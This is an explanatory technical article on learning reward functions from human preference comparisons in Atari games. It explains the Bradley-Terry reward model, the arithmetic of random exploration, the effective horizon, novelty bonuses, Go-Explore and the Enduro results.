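# Exploration difficulty in learning reward functions from human preferences

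## How an agent learns a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a computer agent without anyone writing down what the agent should achieve. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score behaviour, and the agent practises whatever scores well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tried much the same method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game of rooms, keys and traps. With up to 6,800 comparisons per run, the agent made no progress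 unless it also had recordings of a human playing. It probably failed because it almost never did anything that deserved reward, a problem called exploration difficulty. Careless labelling can't explain the failure, because in the runs without recordings the labels came from a program with access to the game's score.

The method is appealing because many goals are easy to judge but hard to specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the robot result, gives the backflip as an example. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons.

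These experiments date from 2017 and 2018, and the method has since become standard for language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text, with labellers choosing the best of four responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to build InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the method as one part of a larger training process, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

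### Agents, rewards and two kinds of learner

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner, or agent, acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation (in the Atari experiments, the last four screen images) and chooses an action by its policy, a rule that maps observations to actions or to probabilities of actions. The environment returns a number, the reward, along with the next observation. An episode runs until some terminal state, such as the end of a game, and then the process restarts. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

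$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Both preference papers set the discount factor γ to 0.99 in their Atari experiments. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away (about seven seconds of play) counts for 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% as much.

The two papers used different learners, and the difference turns out to matter a great deal.

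Ibarz and colleagues used a value-based learner descended from the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The learner's network estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q. An agent that always did this would learn little about the other actions, so with probability ε (epsilon) it takes a random action instead. In the 2013 experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. Ibarz and colleagues started ε at 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 within 100,000 steps, so their agent chose at random about once in a hundred steps for nearly all of a 50-million-step run.

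DQN also stores each step of experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, partly because consecutive frames of a game are too similar to make good training data. One step can be used in many updates, so the network can keep learning from a single lucky event until newer experience replaces it in the memory. In Ibarz and colleagues' set-up, the memory held a million steps.

Christiano and colleagues used a policy-gradient learner for Atari. The best-known member of this family is A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), from Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Here the network outputs the probabilities of the actions directly, and training adjusts them in the direction

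$$\nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\,\big(R_t - V(s_t)\big) + \beta\,\nabla H(\pi(s_t))$$

V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from situation s, so the bracket measures how much better things went than expected. The update makes the action more probable if the bracket is positive and less probable if it is negative. H is the entropy of the policy, which is largest when every action has the same probability. Mnih and colleagues added this entropy bonus because it discouraged the policy from settling too early on one action. Christiano and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.01.

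This kind of learner gets its randomness from sampling the policy's own probabilities, not from an ε. Several copies of the agent play in parallel, and the learner updates on their recent experience instead of keeping a replay memory. In A3C, each copy sends its updates whenever it is ready. A2C, the synchronous form, waits for all of them. OpenAI, which released an implementation of A2C, saw no evidence that the asynchrony improved performance. Christiano and colleagues ran A2C with 16 copies, though both preference papers often write "A3C" when they discuss the results. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, another policy-gradient method.

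The agent finds new behaviour only when it departs by chance from what its policy currently favours, because neither learner steers towards situations it has not seen. Both papers relied on this random exploration wherever the agent had no human recordings to start from.

### The training loop

In the Atari version of Christiano and colleagues, training goes round a loop:

1. The policy plays the game. At the start its network has random weights, so it plays more or less at random.
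2. The software cuts clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, out of this play and puts them in pairs.
3. A person looks at a pair and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The software throws away the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest.
4. The reward model trains on the stored comparisons. It takes four consecutive screen images and outputs one number, the predicted reward.
5. The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the predicted reward in place of the game's score.

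The steps run at the same time, each feeding the next. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the design as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. This separation makes faults easier to diagnose, since either half can go wrong while the other works.

Before training the policy, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons of clips from the untrained policy and fitted the reward model to them, so that the policy would not start by optimising the output of a random network. They then reduced the labelling rate to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. A full human-labelled run used 5,500 comparisons over 50 million steps. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so the labels covered at most 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the agent's play, and the reward model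 had to generalise to the rest.

Christiano and colleagues also tested the simpler approach of collecting all the labels at the beginning, but it performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and produced rallies that repeated endlessly. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the early clips did not contain, and a reward model with no labels for those situations can be badly wrong about them.

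Every clip comes from the agent's own behaviour, so no rule for selecting clips can show the labeller something the agent has not done. The researchers did not assume that they could put the agent in a chosen situation and record what it did. To choose which clips to show, the software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those for which the predictions of three separately trained reward models differed most. This made results worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no gain from it and went back to picking clips at random.

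The instructions to labellers further limit what earns credit. Christiano and colleagues' contractors played each game for five minutes and were then told to choose the clip in which better things happen, judging only what they could see. They were told to ignore how the agent had got there and whether it had reached a more advanced level. A labeller who follows these instructions exactly gives credit for visible events, but none for reaching a promising position.

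### From choices to numbers

A comparison is not a reward. To get from one to the other, both papers assume that the chance of a person preferring a clip grows exponentially with the total reward in it. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two clips and r̂ for the predicted reward of an observation o. Then the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_{o \in \sigma^1} \hat{r}(o)}{\exp \sum_{o \in \sigma^1} \hat{r}(o) + \exp \sum_{o \in \sigma^2} \hat{r}(o)}$$

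This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to derive scores from pairwise comparisons. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Suppose the predicted rewards in the first clip add up to 2 and those in the second to 1. The formula gives e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. Sums of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the sums. Comparisons therefore do not determine the overall level of the reward, and both teams rescaled the model's output to a fixed spread before training the policy on it.

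Fitting the model means choosing r̂ so that its predictions agree with the stored answers. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big( \mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1 - p) \big)$$

where p is the probability from the formula above, that the person prefers the first clip, and the sum runs over all stored pairs. The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person picked the first clip, (0, 1) if the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. In the example, a person who picks the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks the second adds 1.31. Training changes the network's weights so as to bring the total down, which tends to raise the predicted reward of what appears in preferred clips and lower it for what appears in rejected ones. The label does not indicate which of the 25 steps earned the preference. The network can only find that out from many comparisons, by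 picking up what the preferred clips have in common.

A tie adds the least to the loss, log 2 or about 0.69, when the model gives both clips the same total reward. It therefore trains the model to value the two clips equally, but doesn't indicate whether both were good or both were worthless.

People also sometimes press the wrong key, so both teams assumed that one answer in ten is random. Ibarz and colleagues did this by replacing the predicted probability P̂ with 0.9P̂ + 0.05, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%. Without an allowance like this, a few mistakes on obvious pairs could greatly distort the reward model.

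The policy trains on a reward that keeps changing as new labels come in. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods partly because these had worked well with changing rewards before. If a learner uses a replay memory, the rewards stored with old experience go out of date. Ibarz and colleagues therefore stored no rewards and used the current reward model to score each sample when the learner drew it from the memory.

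### Why Atari, and why the score is hidden

A method for learning goals that nobody can write down is hard to evaluate, because there is nothing to measure success against. In Atari games, experimenters can solve this by treating the game's score as the true reward and hiding it from the agent. The agent learns from comparisons alone, and the experimenters then use the score to measure how well it did.

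Christiano and colleagues used the seven games from Mnih and colleagues' 2013 paper: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Ibarz and colleagues dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no recordings of human play, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because exploration is difficult in them.

The true reward can also be used to replace the human labeller with a short program called the synthetic oracle. The program picks the clip that earned more true reward, or answers "tie" if both earned the same. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person can label 750 comparisons an hour, so a full schedule of 6,800 labels would take about nine hours. The oracle answers immediately, and they used it in most of their runs.

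Using an oracle also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If an agent trained on the oracle's labels does badly, then according to Ibarz and colleagues, either the reward model has failed to fit the labels or the agent has failed to maximise the predicted reward. With a human, there are two more possible causes, which are mistakes in labelling and a person who wants something other than a high score. However, the oracle gives no credit for a good attempt that earned no points, whereas a person might.

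The test is fair only if the agent cannot learn the true reward some other way. Atari games show the score on the screen, and a network that learned to read it would hardly need the comparisons, so both teams covered the score with a black rectangle. Christiano and colleagues also blanked out the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game.

The end of a game can leak information about the reward more subtly. An agent that knows when an episode is over can learn that dying cuts off future reward, even if no labeller has indicated that dying is bad. Both teams therefore hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so that it experienced play as one continuous episode. When the oracle did the labelling, they added a penalty at the point where the game had ended (except in Pong), which the agent had to learn about through comparisons, like the rest of the reward.

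This had a side effect in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that has to come up for air. Ibarz and colleagues' agents never learned to surface, because the penalty for ending the game was small and they gained more from the extra shooting time than they lost. Scores stayed low in every condition for a reason that has little to do with exploration, so a poor result in this set-up is not enough to show an exploration problem.

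The method usually worked reasonably well. With 700 human labels per task, Christiano and colleagues' agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics. Results on Atari were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agent matched or nearly matched one trained on the true score in Pong and Beam Rider. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it improved a lot but did not reach that level. Enduro was an exception because A2C learned from human labels but made almost no progress with synthetic ones.

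## How random exploration finds rare behaviour, and how long it takes

Exploration can be hard even when the agent receives the true reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives the game's score at every step, so nobody has to teach it what is good. But it learns nothing about a reward until it first earns that reward by chance. With random exploration, this can take anywhere from a few hours of play to many thousands of years.

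### The wait for a lucky sequence

An Atari joystick with its one button allows 18 different actions. Suppose a reward follows only one exact sequence of ten actions, and the agent picks every action uniformly at random. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

$$p = \left(\frac{1}{18}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{3.6 \times 10^{12}}$$

or 1 in 3.6 trillion. A run of 50 million steps has room for 5 million attempts, so the expected number of successes is 5 million times p, a little over a millionth. Random exploration has no memory, so failed attempts bring success no closer, and the average wait is 1/p attempts. At 15 steps a second, that is about 75,000 years of play.

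Most tasks allow a wider range of actions. If the agent only has to walk to the right, three joystick positions may work (right, up-right and down-right), each with or without the button. Then 6 of the 18 actions work at each step, and the chance of ten good steps in a row is (6/18)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. The same run yields about 85 successes, and the first takes 590,000 steps on average, or 11 hours of play.

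In general, if m of A actions serve at each of L steps, the average wait in attempts is

$$\left(\frac{A}{m}\right)^{L} = e^{\,L \ln (A/m)}$$

Length and strictness multiply in the exponent, so tolerance for error matters as much as length. A task twice as long can still be millions of times easier:

| Steps needed | Actions that serve at each step (of 18) | Chance per attempt | Expected successes in 50 million steps |
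|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 3.6 trillion | 0.0000014 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 in 59,049 | 85 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 9 | 1 in 1 million | 2.4 |
| 70 | 9 | 1 in 10²¹ | practically 0 |
| 70 | 15 | 1 in 350,000 | 2 |

Longer training helps little. With ten times as many attempts, random exploration can find sequences about two steps longer if 6 actions work at each step, and less than one step longer if only one does.

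The 70-step rows are included because *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) puts the first key in Montezuma's Revenge about 70 decisions from the start. To expect to reach the key twice in a run, an agent would need 15 of its 18 actions to be harmless at every step. The game is less forgiving than that, because in the first room the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up the key and go back to one of two doors (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*). In Private Eye, a detective game, Lintunen and Machado count about 600 decisions before the player gets the gun, an important item in the case. Even if 17 of the 18 actions were harmless at every step, the chance of getting the gun would be about 1 in 800 trillion.

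These figures are rough. Real games offer many routes to the same place, and a player can often undo a wrong step, both of which improve the odds. But a single fatal step ends the attempt, which lowers them.

### How intermediate rewards shorten the search

If the game with the exact ten-step sequence also gave a small reward after the fifth step, the agent would find the first half after about 18⁵, or 1.9 million, attempts of five steps each. If it then learned to repeat that half without fail, it would find the second half after another 1.9 million attempts of ten steps each. The total is about 28 million steps, compared with 36 trillion without the extra reward. The search is shorter because the agent can learn one half before looking for the other, so the two search times add up, whereas the odds against the two halves multiply if it has to find both in the same attempt.

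This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the agent can learn from a single success and that the small reward lies on the way to the large one. The search is harder if the game rewards something in the opposite direction.

Deliberately adding rewards for progress is called shaping. It works for the same reason, as long as the designer knows which intermediate steps to reward.

### What epsilon-greedy and entropy bonuses change

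Deep reinforcement learning agents seldom play uniformly at random for long. An epsilon-greedy agent mostly follows its current policy, and Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, give the chance of any particular run of k exploratory actions as

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\right)^{k}$$

Ibarz and colleagues used an ε of 0.01 for nearly all of their training. With 18 actions to choose from, the chance of randomly exploring a particular action at a given step is then 1 in 1,800. The chance is 1 in 3.2 million for a particular sequence of two actions and 1 in 5.8 billion for three.

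Whether epsilon-greedy exploration beats uniform play depends on how good the current policy is. If the policy gets eight of the ten steps right, the agent needs two particular deviations, and the chance per attempt is about 1 in 3.5 million, a million times better than uniform play. If the policy gets none of the ten right, the chance is 1 in 10³², far worse than uniform play. An epsilon-greedy agent therefore searches thoroughly around what it already does and hardly anywhere else. This suits games where improvement comes in small steps, but not games with no reward near the start, because training can't move the policy towards the right route until the agent finds a first reward.

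Policy-gradient learners such as A3C explore through the randomness of their policy, which an entropy bonus helps preserve. Before the agent has earned any reward, the reward term of the update is close to zero, and the entropy term pushes the policy towards choosing all actions equally often. Once rewards arrive, the policy concentrates on the actions that led to them. The probability of other actions can then fall almost to zero, whereas under epsilon-greedy it is always at least ε/18. Bellemare and colleagues wrote that A3C needed the entropy term to produce any sensible results. Even with it, A3C failed to learn in 15 of the 60 Atari games they tried, where learning meant scoring at least 50% better than random play.

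### Jitter and persistence

Another drawback of choosing afresh at every step is that the choices tend to cancel out. An agent that moves left or right with equal chance is typically about ten positions from its start after 100 steps. It needs around 10,000 steps to get 100 positions away.

Dabney and colleagues showed the effect on an open grid where the current policy walked straight down from the top. With ε at 0.5 or less, the agent almost never left a narrow band around that path. Even with ε at 1, it took a very long time to reach the bottom corners.

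Dabney and colleagues' remedy is to repeat the random action. With probability ε, the agent picks a random action and a duration n, drawn with probability proportional to 1/n², and holds the action for n steps. Most durations are short, but about 6% last ten steps or more and 0.6% last a hundred or more. If the agent instead chose every action uniformly at random, the chance that the next nine would all match the first is 1 in 198 billion. Dabney and colleagues compare the method with models of foraging in which an animal picks a direction and keeps to it for a time that is usually short but occasionally very long.

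They tested the method on 57 Atari games with R2D2, a strong value-based learner, trained for 30 billion frames (Atari papers often count screen frames, usually four to a step). Repeating actions cut the average shortfall from human scores from 0.102 to 0.077 and slightly raised the median score. Random Network Distillation, a popular novelty bonus, increased the shortfall to 0.151 and lowered the median by about a third, although it often did better on the games hardest to explore.

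The method assumes that repeating an action takes the agent somewhere useful. Dabney and colleagues expect it to do worse than plain epsilon-greedy in a grid full of mines or in a maze that requires a turn every few steps. They also note that an agent can spend thousands of steps running into a wall. Montezuma's Revenge has traps in every room and so partly resembles the minefield, which means repeating actions alone is unlikely to get an agent far in the game.

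### The effective horizon

The waiting-time formula requires the number of actions that work at each step, which cannot be read directly from a real game. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines a measure that captures the same idea and can be calculated for real games.

In the worst case, with A actions available at each step, exactly one sequence of T actions earns a reward, and any algorithm may have to try about half of all Aᵀ sequences for an even chance of finding it. A better exploration strategy does not help, because a failed attempt rules out only the sequence tried. Yet deep reinforcement learning solves many games with long episodes, so those games must be much easier than the worst case.

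To explain why, they analysed a very simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP, for games without any randomness:

1. From the current position, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random to the end of the game. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the sequence with the best average.
4. Move to the next position and start again.

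There are T positions, Aᵏ sequences at each, m episodes per sequence and T steps per episode, so the total cost in steps is

$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

The effective horizon H is the exponent of A at the best choice of k:

$$H = \min_k \left( k + \log_A m_k \right)$$

Here mₖ is the smallest number of random episodes that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. H is roughly how many steps ahead an agent has to search exhaustively before it can judge the rest by random play. If random play earns clearly more reward after a good move than after a bad one, a few episodes are enough to tell the moves apart, and H is small.

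When only a single sequence of T actions earns a reward, H is about T, which is again the worst case. When every correct action earns a reward, H hardly grows with T. H also stays small if the game gives all those rewards at the end, because random play still earns more on average after a correct action than after a wrong one. Exploration is therefore hard when an almost correct attempt earns no more than a completely wrong one, not merely when rewards are delayed.

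Laidlaw and colleagues got the idea from BRIDGE, a data set of 155 tasks that they had compiled: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 small grid worlds. For each task they listed every reachable state, up to tens of millions, to calculate measures of difficulty directly. In about two-thirds of the tasks, always picking the action after which random play does best was optimal. They also trained two standard learners, DQN and the policy-gradient method PPO (proximal policy optimization), for 5 million steps on each task. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 tasks where this rule was optimal, but in only 15 of the other 51.

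The effective horizon predicted learning time well. The rank correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, close to the correlation between the two learners' actual times (0.77). For the worst-case formula, the correlations were only 0.24 and 0.15. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, a game with three actions in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of training. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, however, and both learners needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

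Some of the results are weaker. With the best cut-off, the measure correctly separated success from failure in 86% of cases for each learner, but DQN succeeded in 75% of the tasks, so guessing "success" every time would have been nearly as accurate for DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues also made 77 versions of the grid worlds with added shaping rewards. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in learning time was only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while an older measure reached 0.70 for DQN.

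Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the game, so the measure is more useful for explaining difficulty than for predicting it. The tasks in BRIDGE lasted 10 to 200 steps, far fewer than in a full game. The measure also doesn't account for generalisation, which lets an agent that has learned to climb one ladder climb the next without a new search.

The original definition requires returning to exactly the same position repeatedly, which is impossible in a game with randomness. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced the averages at each position with a neural network trained on random play. They tested the new algorithm, SQIRL, on versions of the 155 tasks with "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time instead of using the new one. SQIRL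 solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. The second result suggests that when standard learners fail, a few steps of lookahead combined with random play would probably have failed too.

### Which Atari games are hard to explore

Bellemare and colleagues classified the Atari games as easy if local exploration such as epsilon-greedy is enough to reach a high score, and hard if it is not. They divided the hard games into those with dense rewards, where points come often, and those with sparse rewards. They marked some of the easy games as "score exploits" because the agent gets a high score without doing what the game is about.

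The table shows how they classified ten games, along with the average scores of DQN and A3C after 200 million frames with sticky actions and no novelty bonus.

| Game | Exploration | DQN | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | easy | 348 | 0 |
| Beam Rider | easy (score exploit) | 4,653 | 6,130 |
| Seaquest | easy (score exploit) | 1,181 | 1,681 |
| Hero | hard, dense reward | 12,141 | 32,613 |
| Q*bert | hard, dense reward | 5,259 | 15,008 |
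| Freeway | hard, sparse reward | 31 | 0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | hard, sparse reward | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Pitfall! | hard, sparse reward | −84 | −9 |
| Private Eye | hard, sparse reward | 70 | 95 |
| Venture | hard, sparse reward | 55 | 0 |

Dense rewards seem to help a lot when exploration is hard. Both learners scored thousands of points in Hero and Q*bert, which count as hard to explore but have dense rewards. They made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, where rewards are sparse.

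The amount of experience an agent needs before its first reward depends on the learner as well as the game. DQN learned both Enduro and Freeway, for example, but A3C scored zero in both. Getting the reward in Freeway takes persistence but no skill. Bellemare and colleagues ran a fixed policy that did nothing for 250,000 frames, pressed "up" for the next 250,000, and so on, and the chicken crossed the road 1,285 times. An agent that keeps switching between up and down rarely gets across. A value-based learner such as DQN may do better because it repeats the action it rates highest nearly all the time, and that action may happen to be "up".

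### Bonuses for novelty

An agent can earn an extra reward for reaching situations it has rarely seen, rather than relying on chance to find them. In a small grid, it could count its visits to each square and get a bonus that shrinks as the count rises. Counting fails in Atari because almost every screen is new in some detail.

Bellemare and colleagues solved this with a pseudo-count. They trained a model that gives every screen a probability, based on the screens so far. If the model gives a screen the probability ρ before training on it and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

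$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose a screen has appeared once in 100 frames. A model that simply counts gives ρ = 1/100 and, after one more appearance, ρ′ = 2/101, and the formula returns exactly 1. A model that generalises gives similar screens similar probabilities, so a familiar room with the creature in a slightly different place does not count as new. The agent's bonus is

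$$\beta\,(\hat{N} + 0.01)^{-1/2}$$

With β at 0.05, the value used in the DQN experiments, the exploration bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a DQN agent with the bonus had seen 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level after 50 million frames, while one without it had seen two. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, higher than any earlier published result.

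The results depended on a change to DQN's updates as well as on the bonus. DQN normally updates each estimate from its own estimate for the next step, so information about a rare reward spreads backwards slowly. Bellemare and colleagues mixed in the return that the agent had actually received, which carries that information to all the earlier steps at once. With the bonus alone, the agent still explored much more than one with no bonus, but its scores soon fell again. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that the mixed update itself greatly helped exploration where rewards are sparsest. An agent therefore has to learn which steps led to a rare reward, as well as find it.

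Small details of the set-up also mattered. With the bonus, A3C averaged 142 points in Montezuma's Revenge when losing a life ended the episode, and 1,127 when it did not. Across the 60 games, A3C failed to learn 15 without the bonus and 10 with it. The bonus raised the average score in Freeway from 0 to 27, but in some of the hardest games scores barely changed or got worse. The score in Private Eye went from 95 to 100, and in Pitfall! it fell from −9 to −156.

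Later methods, often called curiosity, reward the agent for reaching unexpected outcomes. One version trains a network to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent when the network is wrong. Random Network Distillation trains a network to imitate the output of another network with fixed random weights. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar screens, so the error measures novelty.

An agent rewarded for surprise, measured by its prediction errors, can get stuck watching random noise, which never becomes predictable. This is known as the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a bonus for improving predictions instead, which an agent cannot do with random noise. With this bonus, an agent reached a non-trivial score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while Random Network Distillation needed 50 million. The paper also reports that most such methods still earn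 no points in the game.

### Go-Explore and the dispute over resets

Novelty bonuses can also leave parts of an environment unexplored. Suppose an agent finds two unexplored corridors, goes some way down one, and then switches to the other. By the time it has finished exploring the second, the entrance to the first is familiar and earns no bonus, so nothing draws the agent back to the unexplored part beyond it.

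*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this by keeping a list of places worth returning to. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) summarises the procedure. The program groups similar situations into "cells" and stores the best known way to reach each. It picks a cell, returns to it exactly, explores from there and adds any new cells it finds. If it reaches a known cell with a better score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old entry. In a second phase, an agent learns from the best recorded play to cope with small disturbances.

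The exploration can be entirely random. The method works because returning to a cell lets the search build on partial progress, as an intermediate reward would, without needing a reward. Suppose a route takes 70 steps and 6 of the 18 possible actions work at each step. Random play from the start has a chance of about 1 in 10³³ of completing it. If the program can save its position after every five good steps, it needs 14 searches of about 243 attempts each, or about 3,400 attempts. Even if 999 of every 1,000 attempts started from the wrong cells, it would need only about 3.4 million.

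When Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore, it reported 35,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, about three times the previous record, which Random Network Distillation held. For that score, each cell was an 8-by-11-pixel greyscale copy of the screen. The headline figure of 2,000,000 points came from cells that contained game-specific facts: the character's position, the room, the level and the number of keys.

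Irpan, who wrote a blog post on the day of the announcement, before the paper was out, didn't much mind the game-specific cells. He objected mainly to how Go-Explore returned to them. It either reset the emulator (the software that runs the game) to a saved state or replayed a memorised list of actions in a game without randomness. The second phase also needed resets. The agents that held the earlier record had no such help, and they had played with sticky actions, while the announced Go-Explore scores were achieved without them.

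He thought the lack of sticky actions would be easy to fix by repeating the second phase with them. The resets worried him more, because many of the problems that Montezuma's Revenge is supposed to be practice for do not allow them. He also doubted that a solution found without randomness could always be made robust afterwards. An archer who practises without wind might learn to aim for a tiny target worth 100 points, even though a larger one worth 50 would be a better choice in strong wind.

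Uber replied that nearly all simulators can be reset, so researchers might as well use resets to solve the problem first and deal with randomness later. Go-Explore is good evidence that random actions are enough to find very rare behaviour if the agent doesn't have to rely on luck to get back to states it has already reached, but it is weak evidence that an agent without resets could do the same.

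### The hard games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about the use of resets. *Go-Explore* remains a common baseline, and *TopoExplore* (2026) reuses *Go-Explore*'s game-specific cells for Montezuma's Revenge. It reads the level, room, keys and position directly from the game's memory.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) keeps the resets but drops the cells. Its program runs a group of players in parallel, 32 in some experiments, each taking random actions for 3 to 20 steps at a time. It then picks the surviving player with the most reward or, if several are tied, the one in the least familiar situation. Players that have died restart from that player's position. If all of them die, the program returns them to a point up to 20 stages earlier and tries again. Afterwards, an agent learns a policy from the recorded play.

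Mhammedi and Cohan report the best scores so far on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture for a method without game-specific knowledge. Their search took about a tenth as many steps as methods that use novelty bonuses. They argue that bonuses are inefficient because the agent has to keep relearning its policy as the bonus moves. The comparison doesn't quite isolate that cause, because their program, unlike ordinary bonus methods, can reset the game. They acknowledge that resets are often impractical on physical machines.

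Lintunen and Machado tested their agent, Wayfarer, under conditions closer to those of the preference experiments, in that neither depended on resets. Wayfarer plays a single game at a time, with sticky actions. It looks for features of the screen that change slowly and depend on its actions, such as which part of a level it is in. It then learns extended behaviours, called options, that push each feature up or down. Choosing an option counts as one decision, so reaching the first key takes a handful of decisions instead of 70. In Private Eye, a single option led all the way to the gun after 6% of the training. That example is hand-picked, but options also raised scores overall, with the median about two and a half times as high as without them.

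Wayfarer outscored the other agents on both Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but humans matched or beat every agent in five of the ten games Lintunen and Machado tested, including those two. In Pitfall!, Wayfarer learned to cross a deadly puddle and climb out of holes, but no agent finished with a positive score.

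## Enduro: feedback that fails with one learner and works with another

In the racing game Enduro, DQN learns from the game's score but A3C does not. However, A2C, the synchronous version of A3C, learned the game from human labels. These results help separate the effect of the learner from the effect of the feedback.

### Why random driving earns nothing

The rules are in *Enduro*, a page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for the Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers use to run Atari games. The player earns one point for each car overtaken and must overtake 200 cars on the first day and 300 on each later day. Missing a day's quota ends the game. A score of 348, DQN's average in Bellemare and colleagues' experiments, therefore means meeting the first day's quota and about half of the second's.

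By default, the game has nine actions, and only three of them press the accelerator button. An agent that acts uniformly at random accelerates a third of the time, in bursts that average 1.5 steps (a tenth of a second), and steers just as erratically.

In a student project, *AA228 Final Report*, Schleede, Hsieh and Share (2018) tried holding down each of Enduro's nine actions for a whole game. Accelerating without steering scored 16 points, and the other eight actions scored nothing. The first points in Enduro therefore take persistence but hardly any skill, much like those in Freeway.

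Schleede and colleagues also describe a rule that the documentation leaves out. The player loses a point whenever another car overtakes, but the total cannot fall below zero. A slow car at the start of a game has no points to lose, so the agent cannot learn from the score that being overtaken is bad. If the agent does pass a car, it may lose the point again a moment later. Random play averaged 0.0 points in the *SLM Lab* benchmark of Keng, Graesser and Cvitkovic (2019), but this is a net figure, so the random agent may have passed a few cars.

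The lost points appear in the paper that introduced A3C. Mnih and colleagues started the agents partway through games that humans had played, so there were presumably points on the counter already. Extra training made no difference to A3C, which scored −82.2 after one day and −82.5 after four. Plain DQN scored 476, and two improved versions, Double DQN and Dueling DQN, scored 1,217 and 2,077.

### Two learners and three sources of reward

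Christiano and colleagues trained A2C on Enduro with the true score, with synthetic labels and with 5,500 human labels. A2C did badly with the first two. With human labels, it beat the agent trained on the true score and did about as well as DQN. They attribute the failures to the difficulty of passing cars through random exploration, and the success to the labellers, who shaped the reward because they tended to "reward any progress towards passing cars".

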